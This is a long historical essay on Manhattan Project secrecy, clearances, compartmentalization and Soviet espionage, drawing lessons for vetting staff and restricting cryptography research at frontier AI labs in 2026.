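Officials also made deals with local newspapers. Colonel Franklin Matthias, who ran the plutonium site at Hanford, Washington, persuaded papers not to write about it by promising to tell them when the story broke. The Atomic Heritage Foundation reports that he kept his promise on the day of the Hiroshima bombing.

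The Manhattan District checked compliance by monitoring some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. Stories still got past the code in late 1943, and a few months later John Raper, a columnist for *The Cleveland Press*, came across Los Alamos and wrote a more revealing one. He named the town and its director, Oppenheimer, described the military guard and hinted at work on explosives. The Atomic Heritage Foundation calls this arguably the worst leak of the project. A voluntary code could not prevent such leaks, because any writer who didn't know the rule or didn't care about it could cause one.

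In August 1943, less than two months after Price's note, the science-fiction editor John W. Campbell was corresponding with the writer Cleve Cartmill about a story featuring a "super-bomb". Army investigators visited Campbell after he printed the story, which included details about uranium-235, in early 1944.

Some of the enforcement looks excessive. In 1945 two intelligence officers summoned Abe Krash, the editor of the University of Chicago's student newspaper, over a profile of the physicist Arthur Compton. They told him that it could alert enemy agents to military research in the city. Krash later called this preposterous, because anyone could walk into the university's dining hall and see Fermi and Szilard having lunch.

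### Releasing the Smyth Report

The US government published the Smyth Report on 11 August 1945. Groves, who had enforced secrecy for three years, supported the release. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, drawing on the historian Alex Wellerstein, gives three reasons for the release, including that the public in a democracy ought to know about something so important and that officials expected the Soviet Union to obtain most of the information easily anyway.

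The third reason was that tens of thousands of former employees could now talk, and reporters were looking for them. A single official text would show everyone what they could discuss and what remained secret. Groves feared that without one, leaks would "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress". He would also have had no control over what the leaks left out.

Groves and his critics disagreed about which information was useful to a rival. Groves guarded the most advanced technical details. His critics thought that a general outline of the American program would save another country a great deal of time by showing which methods had worked. The historian Michael Gordin judges that the critics were "more right than wrong" in the late 1940s. Soviet engineers used the report as a guide to separating isotopes and a checklist of problems to solve, and thousands of newcomers to the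 Soviet project learned nuclear engineering from it.

Gordin's judgment needs qualifying, because the report was especially useful when Soviet spies had already supplied some of what it omitted. Neither Groves nor his critics knew this. Without the spies, the omissions would have kept more information from the Soviets. It is therefore hard to say how much time the report alone saved them. Stalin's decision to follow the American route as closely as possible rested on both sources.

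Later attempts to take facts back did not work well. The first printing of the Smyth Report mentioned that fission by-products had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from running. A later edition dropped the sentence, so readers who compared the two could see which fact the Army regretted releasing. The Russian blogger voiks, in *Солженицын и «Отчет Смита»* ("Solzhenitsyn and the Smyth Report"), reposts an analysis that quotes an American admission that the information was certainly compromised.

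In early 1946 a group of physicists submitted a book on nuclear physics to the publisher McGraw-Hill and ran into trouble over secrecy. They argued that any physicist in any country could work out its contents from Smyth's report and recent journals, according to Physics Today.

### AI labs and code-breaking in 2026

The closest present case concerns mathematics. In 2026 frontier AI labs found that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on problems relevant to breaking encryption, which protects banking, messages and most other internet traffic. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, about this progress. The labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The talks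 began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

The government then asked the labs to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times account that the NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei could not establish whether every lab complied, but two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three labs had, according to a 7 December story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One source said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's work had nearly stopped in November.

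On 2 December the NSA and several technology companies announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than experts had believed. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The two companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

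This resembles the compromise behind the Smyth Report. The public had to know the weaknesses existed before it could replace the vulnerable systems, but foreign researchers also learned from the announcement that there was something to find. Even before the announcement, rumors were circulating online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher, and a news outlet had reported OpenAI's pause.

According to the Reuters story, the NSA is now considering stricter rules, including government clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, limits on what commercial users can do with the models, and a first look for the agency at any significant finding. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. A milder precedent dates from around 1980, when NSA officials worried about academic papers on cryptography. A panel of university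 representatives and agency staff backed a voluntary system in which authors could submit papers to the agency before publication and still publish over its objections. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and largely failed.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the new effort would also fail, because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's similar argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless said that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds.

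Soghoian's objection is a strong argument against expecting permanent secrecy. Joliot-Curie's refusal in 1939 showed how little a pact can do when a capable group stays outside it, and Chinese labs are outside this one. But a pause might still gain some time. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the American work, and China cannot steal results that a lab has not produced. The pause would probably not gain much time. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months of research, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind. The pause also delays defenders if the research would have found weaknesses that they could fix.

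Requiring clearances would also create a problem that Breit's committee, which only reviewed papers, did not face. American labs employ foreign experts around the world, and would have to seek exemptions for them or restrict key research to American staff. The government could also classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and bar them from seeing it.

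## Clearing people quickly

The clearances the NSA is considering for cryptographic research would apply to people who already work at AI labs and know the labs' secrets. The bomb project had the same problem in 1942. Its scientists had been studying uranium for two years, and sending them home until they had been investigated would have delayed the work. Officials let most people start after a quick check, then looked harder at those whose records raised doubts.

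### How a wartime clearance worked

Applicants for clearance first filled out a questionnaire listing their birthplace, citizenship, relatives, past addresses, employers, organizations and references. They also gave fingerprints, which the FBI compared with its criminal records. Investigators then searched police, FBI and military intelligence files for the applicant's name. According to the Nuclear Museum, the purpose was to rule out people with a criminal history or suspicious links to Axis sympathizers.

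For laborers who would learn little, this was usually enough. In other cases, agents made a second, more thorough investigation and questioned people who knew the applicant. According to FAS, they often did this because the first check had turned up something worrying or too little information. Scientists who had recently come from Axis-controlled countries were typical cases, presumably because the enemy held the relevant records.

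Applicants could often begin work on an interim clearance, which let them see secrets before their investigation was complete. Senior officials could also overrule a refusal. In February 1942 the Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, one of the leading physicists in the uranium work, because he had signed petitions that it considered too radical. Vannevar Bush, the head of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), overruled the Navy.

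Wellerstein summarizes Bush's reasoning in *Documents from Restricted Data*. Newspapers and journals were already speculating about uranium, so physicists outside the project could spread information too. Bush thought it might be safer to bring in even a doubtful physicist, who could then be controlled through a secrecy oath and observation, than to leave him free to talk. He added that if the project came close to a bomb, it would be wise to bring in practically every American physicist who knew the subject.

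### What the checks could find

File checks were good at finding what was already on record, such as a conviction, a false name or open membership in a suspect organization, but much worse at identifying disloyal people. In June 1941 Congress gave the FBI $100,000 to investigate federal employees who belonged to subversive organizations. *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission* (Wulf, 1976) reports that several thousand complaints led to 36 dismissals. A government committee called the results "utterly disproportionate to the resources expended". Wulf suggests that agencies were unprepared for such cases and did not count most communist front organizations as subversive, so the low figure does not prove that disloyalty was rare.

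Investigators also kept reaching unsupported verdicts like those that had appalled Lansdale in 1941. He thought Communist Party membership was a sound reason to refuse someone, but that very liberal opinions or membership in a front organization only justified further investigation. He found it hard to make colleagues see the difference. In one case an agent decided that an Army major of German descent had Nazi sympathies because the major had belonged to a German-American association in Cincinnati. An intelligence officer who did not want to overrule the agent sent the report to General George Patton, who had the major locked up aboard a troopship for a voyage to North Africa and back. Lansdale thought the major was innocent but could not change Patton's mind.

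A background check also covers a person's life only up to the day it ends. Ted Hall joined Los Alamos in January 1944, aged 18, months before he offered to spy for the Soviets. An investigator could have learned that he was a communist who had organized workers while at college, but not that he would become a spy, because he had not yet decided to.

### Oppenheimer and Fuchs

J. Robert Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance from the OSRD when Groves chose him to direct Los Alamos in February 1943. His file was bad by the standards of the time. During the 1930s he had regularly given money to causes the Communist Party supported, and he sent contributions for Spanish war relief through the party until the spring of 1942. His wife, brother and sister-in-law were former communists. According to FAS's account, he never joined the party, although some historians now think he did.

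On 29 June 1943 Boris Pash, who was investigating the Berkeley laboratory, reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Pash suggested replacing him, training a deputy who could take over, or warning him in Washington and putting him under guard. Groves visited Los Alamos and in mid-July ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared "without delay", whatever his file contained, because he was "absolutely essential to the project".

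Groves overruled his security officers' judgment of Oppenheimer, as people often say, but Pash himself had recommended the third option, which kept Oppenheimer in the job. Pash expected that a man with so much to gain from success would protect his own reputation.

The decision soon looked riskier. In August Oppenheimer told Pash that a friend had been a go-between for Soviet officials seeking information from Berkeley, but refused to name him. He named Haakon Chevalier only when Groves ordered him to. FAS considers it unlikely that Chevalier passed anything on. Groves kept Oppenheimer on, and no good evidence has emerged that Oppenheimer gave secrets to the Soviet Union.

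Klaus Fuchs had a similar past. He had been a Communist Party activist in Germany, which, as *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* explains, made him a target of the Gestapo and drove him to England. In 1934 the German consul in Bristol told the local police that Fuchs was a communist. The report reached MI5, Britain's domestic security service, which gave it little weight because it came from the Nazis. MI5 then had four more chances to act on it:

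- In 1941 the physicist Rudolf Peierls wanted Fuchs for uranium research in Birmingham. An informant among German refugees told MI5 that Fuchs was well known in communist circles, but the ministry in charge of the work employed him anyway.
- In 1942 Fuchs applied for British citizenship, and MI5 did not object.
- In late 1943 he joined the British team going to the United States. A few weeks after he arrived, MI5 officers argued that he would find it harder to meet communists there, and advised against telling the Americans about his politics.
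- In 1946 he returned to a senior post at Harwell, Britain's atomic research center. MI5 opened his mail for a few months, found nothing and let him stay.

Groves accepted the British government's assurance that it had cleared its scientists and did not have them investigated again. As a result, the Americans never weighed the reports about Fuchs.

On paper, the cases of Oppenheimer and Fuchs were hard to tell apart. Both had communist associations, neither was known to have given secrets to the Soviets, and the project badly needed both men's skills. A rule strict enough to exclude Fuchs would have excluded Oppenheimer too. The main difference was how they were treated after the decision. Groves knew what was in Oppenheimer's file and had him watched, but nobody in America singled out Fuchs for surveillance because nobody there knew of a reason to.

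The British procedure was also less thorough, consisting mostly of looking up a name in MI5's files, a method later called negative vetting. Britain began "positive vetting" only in the early 1950s, after Fuchs had confessed. Under this system, investigators actively looked into the backgrounds of people in the most sensitive posts.

### Recruiting through acquaintances

Bletchley Park relied even less on formal investigation when it recruited its first wartime codebreakers. Before the war Alastair Denniston, who ran the British codebreaking organization, asked contacts at Oxford and Cambridge to suggest what he called "men of the professor type". By September 1939 he had a list of academics who had agreed to come, and the mathematician Alan Turing reported for work the day after Britain declared war. Recruits then brought in people they knew. Gordon Welchman, a Cambridge mathematician, recruited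 his friend Stuart Milner-Barry, a chess player, who brought in the British chess champion Hugh Alexander.

A recommendation from someone who had known the recruit for years was faster than any file check could have been, and it contained information that a police record did not, especially about ability and discretion. But a friend could vouch only for what he had seen, and Soviet intelligence had been recruiting at Cambridge during the same years. One of its agents, the Cambridge graduate John Cairncross, worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943.

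AI labs also hire partly through former colleagues and classmates. This probably helps them avoid impostors, but it would do little to stop an established researcher who had changed sides.

### The postwar correction

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took away much of the discretion Groves had used. It required the FBI to investigate a person's "character, associations, and loyalty" before the new Atomic Energy Commission could let them see restricted data, the legal term for secrets about atomic weapons and their materials. The requirement applied even to people the Army had cleared during the war.

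According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Third Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1948), the FBI had completed more than 40,000 full background investigations by February 1948, 13 months after the Commission took over the program. That is around 3,000 a month if the work began with the takeover. The Commission also tried to reduce the number of people who needed clearing. At its building sites, it finished the ordinary construction before starting the secret work, so that fewer construction workers had to know about it.

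Cases with political complications took longer. Edward Condon, a physicist who directed the National Bureau of Standards, had to be cleared again under the Act. Physics Today's *Condon Cleared* (1948) reports that the Commission announced his clearance in July 1948, after two FBI investigations. The commissioners had "no question whatever" about his loyalty.

Contractors could not always wait for full FBI reports. In early 1949 the firm building the Pacific nuclear test site began sending men overseas after checking only police and FBI files in the Los Angeles area, which took a few days. The full reports, when they arrived, contained considerable damaging information about men already overseas. In August the Commission began also requiring a search of the FBI's central files in Washington, which was safer but took at least 30 days.

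Other early evidence is more favorable to interim clearance. An undated internal review released by the NSA followed 554 people whom the agency had hired before completing their background investigations. The agency dismissed five of them because of those investigations. During the same period, it rejected several hundred other applicants on the basis of a national file check and a polygraph interview. The NSA's first check probably worked better than the builders' because it searched national records and questioned applicants directly, while the builders had relied on one city's files. A quick check can apparently find most of what a slow one would. Neither figure includes spies whom the full investigation also missed.

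By 1952 Congress had accepted that the FBI could not keep investigating everyone. It transferred investigations of most contractors' employees to the Civil Service Commission. The FBI continued to investigate the Atomic Energy Commission's own staff, contractors' employees in the most sensitive posts, and cases of suspected disloyalty.

Vetting had meanwhile spread far beyond atomic work. In March 1947 President Truman ordered a loyalty check on every federal employee and applicant. According to Wulf, the check drew on the files of the FBI, military intelligence, the Civil Service Commission, the House Un-American Activities Committee and local police, as well as on schools, former employers and references. A full investigation followed only if these sources produced something damaging or the post was especially sensitive. By 1953 investigators had referred 26,236 people to loyalty boards.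 The government dismissed or refused 560 of them on loyalty grounds, and another 6,828 cases ended because the applicant withdrew. Seth Richardson, who chaired the program's review board, told a Senate committee in 1950 that the program had not uncovered any cases of espionage.

President Eisenhower replaced the program in April 1953 with a stricter one. An agency now had to find that employing someone was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", and it could count drunkenness, drug addiction, mental illness, homosexuality or exposure to blackmail against the person. Some of these are still reasonable things to ask about for a sensitive post, but the order covered every federal job. The administration also called everyone it removed a "security risk", which many people took to mean a communist. A commission that Congress set up in 1955 concluded that the great majority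 of these removals had been ordinary judgments about suitability. In 1956 the Supreme Court limited the program to sensitive positions.

Oppenheimer lost his clearance under the new rules in 1954. The Commission had known most of the facts about his communist associations for years, but he had since opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Wulf regards the case as a dispute over military policy that Oppenheimer's opponents fought through a security hearing. The US energy secretary annulled the decision in 2022.

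### Qian Xuesen

The most damaging exclusion of the period was probably that of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket engineer. He came to the United States in 1935, helped found what became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and received a clearance during the war although he was still a Chinese citizen. In 1945 the Army Air Forces sent him to Germany to question captured rocket scientists.

In June 1950 the government withdrew Qian's clearance because the FBI believed he had belonged to a communist group in Pasadena in the late 1930s. He denied it, and the evidence was weak. Unable to continue his research, he decided to return to China. Officials then stopped him from leaving because of what he knew, held him for about two weeks and restricted his movements for five years. They let him leave in 1955, around the time China released captured American airmen. He went on to lead the development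 of China's ballistic missiles.

Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official when Qian's case began, later called it the stupidest thing the United States had ever done. Kimball was assuming that Qian would otherwise have stayed, which seems likely, since Qian had applied for American citizenship in 1949. China would surely have built missiles without him, but later and with more difficulty. Qian still had his knowledge after losing his clearance, and the five-year delay in his departure did not make him less useful to China.

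### How long a clearance takes now

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency now conducts most American background investigations. Employees of private companies wait an average of 243 days for an initial Top Secret clearance, according to the latest figures from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers. The paperwork takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126.

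Official figures for the government as a whole are lower than those for contractors. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, cites 205 days for Top Secret in the last quarter of 2025, and notes that the official figure for Secret that quarter changed from 104 days to 92 without explanation. The government-wide averages are lower partly because they include a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out. The contractor figure is the right one for an AI lab.

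| Measure | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors, start to finish (ClearanceJobs) | 243 days | 197 days |
| Whole government, start to finish (Jones) | 205 days | 92 days |
| Investigation stage only (Performance Accountability Council) | 60 days | 40 days |

The last row comes from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees federal vetting, says investigations for Top Secret and similar posts once took 157 days, so the government has shown that it can speed up this stage. Contractors now spend longer waiting for a decision than they do under investigation.

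All these numbers warrant some caution. The investigation times cover only the fastest 90% of cases, and ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) says the same of its contractor times. *What DCSA Actually Does*, an article for employers, cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional audit agency, that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate. The wait can also grow quickly. Pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by midyear.

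The council estimates that about 80% of people still begin work on interim access, after a preliminary decision based on clean forms, fingerprints and a few productive record checks. The estimate is rough because only about half of agencies had recently supplied data. The council wants most preliminary decisions for Top Secret-level posts to take no more than 45 days by late 2028. People who already hold a clearance can transfer to a new job much faster, in about two days within the Defense Department, so a lab could save months by hiring some security staff who are already cleared.

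The largest change since the war is what happens after people are cleared. Investigators used to re-examine them every five or ten years. Under continuous vetting, computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records and send alerts to security staff. This partly solves the problem of clearances going out of date, but it also creates work. In one quarter of 2026, the number of cases needing further investigation after an alert rose from 9,000 to 27,000. Continuous vetting would probably detect an employee's arrest or sudden debts, but it would not have detected Hall's visit to a Soviet representative, which left no record in any file the government searched.

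### Clearing a frontier AI lab

Suppose a government decided to clear a lab of 5,000 people. The time would depend mainly on four assumptions:

- About 2,000 employees need a Top Secret clearance because they can reach model weights or algorithmic secrets. This matches Dean's estimate of how many people at a leading lab have broad access to its research.
- The other 3,000 can work without that access.
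- About 30% of the 2,000 are not US citizens.
- The government has already approved the company to hold classified information and sponsors every application on the first day.

Under these assumptions, 1,400 citizens would enter the clearance system. They would add only about 1% to the investigations now pending, and the FBI of 1947 could have handled that many in less than a month. The number of people is therefore a smaller obstacle than the time each case takes. Most of the 1,400 could probably have interim access within two or three months. At current contractor speeds, a typical final decision would take about eight months, and the slowest tenth, some 140 people, might wait more than a year.

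A government in a hurry could cut the average clearance time to about five months by deciding each case within a month, even if the paperwork and investigation still took as long as they now do for contractors. The lab could not do the same vetting alone, partly because employment law limits what a private company may ask and act on.

The citizenship assumption is the weakest of the four, because labs do not generally publish their researchers' nationalities. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that about 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many of those who studied abroad have since become citizens, so the share of foreign nationals must be lower than the share with foreign degrees. Naturalized citizens can hold clearances, although close relatives in China would complicate many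 cases.

Foreign nationals generally cannot get a security clearance. In rare cases the government grants them limited authorization, but only up to the Secret level. This rule would leave about 600 of the lab's 2,000 most important people without a normal route to clearance, however quickly the investigators worked. The bomb project could not have operated under such a rule. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he produced the first chain reaction in December 1942, and Leo Szilard did not become an American citizen until 1943.

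A government could make exceptions for the 600 and watch them closely, as Bush proposed for doubtful physicists. It could instead move them to work that did not require secrets, which would slow the lab. Dismissing them would be riskier, because they would take the algorithmic secrets with them and some would join foreign competitors.

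## Compartmentalization, isolated sites and their cost to the work

Background checks sometimes miss spies, so a secret program also has to limit what each person can learn. The bomb project's civilian committees had compartmentalized their research since 1940. From 1942 the Army extended the practice to factories, suppliers and even Congress, and many of the project's scientists complained that it slowed them down.

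### The two rules in practice

The Manhattan District let people have classified information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much as their jobs required. An engineer designing a pump, for example, might need to know which gas it would carry but not what the plant produced. Rank did not count as a need, so officials could refuse a general as well as a laborer.

According to FAS, the District told managers to divide employees into small teams and barred the teams from inspecting or discussing one another's work. It broke up production plant blueprints so that nobody holding a few sheets could see much of the whole. Under equipment orders, a firm was not to make and assemble an item in the same place. Plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers, because a single supplier might have guessed the purpose from the full list.

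Security staff also assigned code names. Los Alamos became Site Y, and Arthur Compton became A. H. Comas. Plutonium was "94", its atomic number, so a physicist who had followed the subject until 1940 could probably have interpreted the name. Smith, the historian of Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant, notes that people at the site could not even say the word "uranium". Workers at the plant needed some idea of what they were doing, so officials invented a plausible but false account of the process and its product. The officials warned workers that they were sharing it only to help them do their jobs, which presumably made the story more convincing.

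Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1% of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that it aimed to build an atomic weapon, as Shapin (2021) reports in *Loose Talk*, a review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy. That would have been about 1,300 people at the project's peak.

Dividing the work so finely could attract attention. John Raper's column in *The Cleveland Press* repeated gossip that no mechanic at Los Alamos was allowed to finish a piece of work. In *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, Wellerstein (2013) calls this an exaggeration, but thinks the claim would have suggested to a spy that the site was important. Wellerstein also recounts Henry Smyth's joke that, because he ran two of the project's divisions, the rules barred him from talking to himself.

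The Army had inherited the basic rules, but the detailed procedures took longer. A small staff hurriedly wrote a first security manual, and a fuller bulletin followed in November 1943. The District did not create a separate section for safeguarding information until May 1944, almost two years after the Army took over. Under its program, officials studied every aspect of the project to decide how secret each should be.

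### The Chicago agreement of June 1943

Some laboratories needed one another's results to do their work. The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago studied plutonium and the reactors that would make it, while Los Alamos was designing a bomb that would use it. In June 1943 Groves met Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, and Oppenheimer to settle what their staffs could tell each other.

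The agreement allowed the two laboratories to exchange only information that would benefit the work at both. It listed what their staffs could and could not share, and it prohibited exchanges about subjects including production reactors, weapons and time schedules. It also named the people at each laboratory who could take part and required them to use formal reports, secret letters, or visits and conferences. The most sensitive or doubtful matters could be discussed only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader visited Chicago. Under District practice, anything outside such an agreement needed special permission from the district engineer or Groves.

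If a Chicago chemist found that plutonium metal behaved unexpectedly, the chemist could give the finding to one of the named people, who could send it to Los Alamos in a report because it would help both laboratories. But if a Los Alamos physicist wanted to know when enough plutonium would arrive for an experiment, Groves would have had to make an exception, because the question concerned a schedule. Groves forbade the staff to discuss production schedules, or engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge, although the Department of Energy considers both to have been vital to Los Alamos.

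The agreement's stated aim was nevertheless "as rapid and effective interchange of information as possible". Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worried that the rules might be too strict. In the following weeks, Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller were troubled by how little contact Los Alamos had with related laboratories.

### Closed outside, open inside

Groves wanted Los Alamos to be the project's most secure site. Oppenheimer insisted that its scientists be able to talk freely to one another, and conceded that this would require tight controls on contact with outsiders.

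The laboratory stood on a mesa about 35 miles from Santa Fe. A wire fence nine and a half feet high, lit by 159 floodlights, surrounded its technical area, and another fence enclosed the whole community. The security office monitored some long-distance telephone calls and reviewed every telegram. Until the fall of 1944, the rules allowed residents to leave the immediate area only in emergencies. Yet in March 1944 the post's commander wrote that many of the staff went into town for shopping and weekends, so the rule must have had exceptions or been ignored.

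The laboratory's neighbors knew it existed despite its isolation. In the letter Wellerstein quotes, the commander wrote that thousands of local construction workers had worked there. The former head of a boys' school on the site had told him that everyone in Santa Fe knew about some sort of scientific project. Their curiosity had faded after several months in which they learned nothing more.

At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer's rules were looser than the District's. By June 1943 anyone could see a document if having it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. This test was much easier to meet than the District's "minimum necessary". Group leaders could release particular pieces of information, and division leaders could recommend a cleared person for general access. Oppenheimer urged people to think before they spoke but did not otherwise regulate conversation.

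The laboratory also held a colloquium, which soon became weekly, where scientists discussed technical problems across groups. Groves complained that it revealed too much about the project as a whole, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientific staff but excluding others, such as technicians.

This openness helped any spy on the scientific staff. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall could learn about other groups' work without arousing suspicion, because the laboratory encouraged its scientists to do so. The machinist David Greenglass, whose job excluded him from the colloquium, knew far less than Fuchs.

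The barriers between sites seem to have worked better. According to Shapin, Fuchs apparently knew little about plutonium production, one of the subjects Groves had tried to keep out of Los Alamos.

### Keeping Congress out

Groves applied the need-to-know rule to members of Congress too. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) quotes a letter from the end of 1942 in which Vannevar Bush told President Roosevelt that developing the bomb would cost $400 million. Bush warned that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", and recommended that Congress provide money for Roosevelt to spend at his discretion. He also doubted that a committee would see the bomb as a worthwhile gamble rather than science fiction.

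At first the District drew on money that Congress had approved for the Army's engineers. This became impractical when the project's leaders estimated they would need at least $600 million for fiscal year 1945. Roosevelt told them to brief the leaders of both parties.

On 18 February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff General George Marshall and Bush met three House leaders in Speaker Sam Rayburn's office. Stimson covered the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and the bomb's likely power, and Marshall described its place in Allied strategy. The congressmen promised to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose. In June Stimson and Bush briefed four senators, with a budget officer standing in for Marshall. By Shapin's account, Groves later counted seven informed members of Congress, the same number briefed at the two meetings.

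Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how Congress approved $800 million in 1944 under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates and found no questions about it. One senator was invited by telephone an hour before the briefing and instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going. The secret nearly got out when one of the informed congressmen apparently told a reporter, but Rayburn saw them talking and persuaded the reporter not to write about it.

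A few members of Congress were harder to satisfy. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, spent years trying to audit the project. He worked out part of its goal and told a constituent, so Wellerstein thinks the fear of congressional leaks may have been justified. Truman received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945.

Albert Engel, a Republican congressman who toured military sites at his own expense looking for waste, had agreed in late 1943 not to visit Oak Ridge. In February 1945 he refused to approve more money without an inspection. Stimson and another congressman promised him a visit to some of the project's outlying installations, which persuaded him not to object on the House floor. In May Engel and four other members of the House Appropriations Committee spent two days at Oak Ridge and came back ready to support the budget.

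Secrecy toward Congress held for as long as the project needed it, but it removed the usual check on spending. The project cost five times Bush's estimate, and most members had no chance to ask why.

### Whether secrecy at home helped Soviet spies

Wellerstein argues in *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?* (The National Interest) that Congress was in a way a bigger threat to the atomic bomb project than Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union, because it could have ended the funding. Soviet spies had no interest in stopping the work.

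After the war, Groves listed eight aims of the project's secrecy. Three concerned Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union, Wellerstein said in a 2013 interview for the oral history collection Voices of the Manhattan Project. Others were to keep the scientists focused, keep Congress out, and stop people from taking arguments about the bomb to the president.

Wellerstein's account supports the argument that secrecy at home drew effort away from catching Soviet spies. It fits Groves's postwar admission that his staff had concentrated on leaks, and the project's count of 15 leak cases for every suspected case of espionage. The fear of publicity that spared the Berkeley suspects a trial also affected the case of Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project, and Arthur Adams, a Soviet military intelligence officer. No one was arrested in that case, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story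 of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (2023).

However, the case totals do not show how much time agents spent on each kind of work. Tracing leaks was also partly a search for spies, since a careless remark might lead agents to one. And more agents would not necessarily have caught Fuchs, whose vetting Groves had left to the British. The argument plausibly describes Groves's priorities, but the evidence that those priorities changed the outcome is weak.

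### How much time it cost

Leo Szilard made the largest claim about delay. He told a congressional committee after the war that compartmentalization had kept scientists from realizing they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he said, because the facts that had to be combined were in different compartments. If he was right, the first bomb could have been ready in early 1944, while Germany was still fighting.

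Szilard knew the early work well, but he was estimating what would have happened under different rules. Most of the delay he described also seems to have occurred before Groves took charge. In Voices of the Manhattan Project, Wellerstein says that the American effort was small and disorganized until late 1941, when a British report convinced leading scientists that a bomb would need relatively little enriched uranium. Their earlier doubts could explain much of the delay even if compartmentalization had no effect.

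Edward Condon resigned from Los Alamos on 26 April 1943, after about a month there. According to *Here's your damned organization chart*, an article on the laboratory's history, he believed the security rules would prevent effective contact with the rest of the project. He told Oppenheimer that the policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". His departure shows that the laboratory lost a senior physicist over the rules. It is weaker evidence of how they worked later, because he left before the Chicago agreement and before Oppenheimer had settled the laboratory's own rules on sharing information.

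Other complaints from the time carry more weight because they came from people who helped run the project. In December 1942 Compton suggested exempting more responsible people from compartmentalization, and Tolman, who worried about the Chicago agreement, was part of Groves's own circle. Both men warned of delays but did not measure them.

In September 1945 James Franck, a German-born physicist who had worked on the project, said that the secrecy policy had wasted talent and lost "precious time", though he did not estimate how much. He also admitted that the Army officers had been unrelenting about secrecy and "had to be". Franck had disliked the rules, so his admission that they were necessary is more persuasive than the same opinion would be from Groves.

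Groves replied to such criticism that compartmentalization had "greatly improved overall efficiency" by making people "stick to their knitting". He thought scientists with plenty of money would otherwise pursue whatever interested them, and Wellerstein thinks he was not entirely wrong. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, stresses that Groves saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical components. This makes his claim more plausible for the factories, where most employees could do their jobs without knowing the purpose. Research depends much more on combining results from different groups, so partitions could also hamper work at an AI lab.

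Groves's concessions to Los Alamos are evidence against applying his claim to research. The laboratory had some of the project's hardest scientific problems, yet he let it keep its colloquium and looser rules, and it designed and built the weapons in less than three years. This shows that the project could finish quickly without applying stricter rules everywhere, though it doesn't prove that such rules would have failed.

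## What Soviet intelligence obtained from the bomb project

At least four people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union, and two of them were scientists who could join the open discussions Oppenheimer had insisted on. Others spied in Britain, in Canada and at the project's other American sites. Together they supplied about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. American agents found some of the spies during the war, but none of those at Los Alamos.

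Two Soviet services ran the spies: the foreign intelligence service later known as the KGB, and the GRU, the Red Army's intelligence directorate. The services sometimes did not know each other's sources.

### Britain, from 1941

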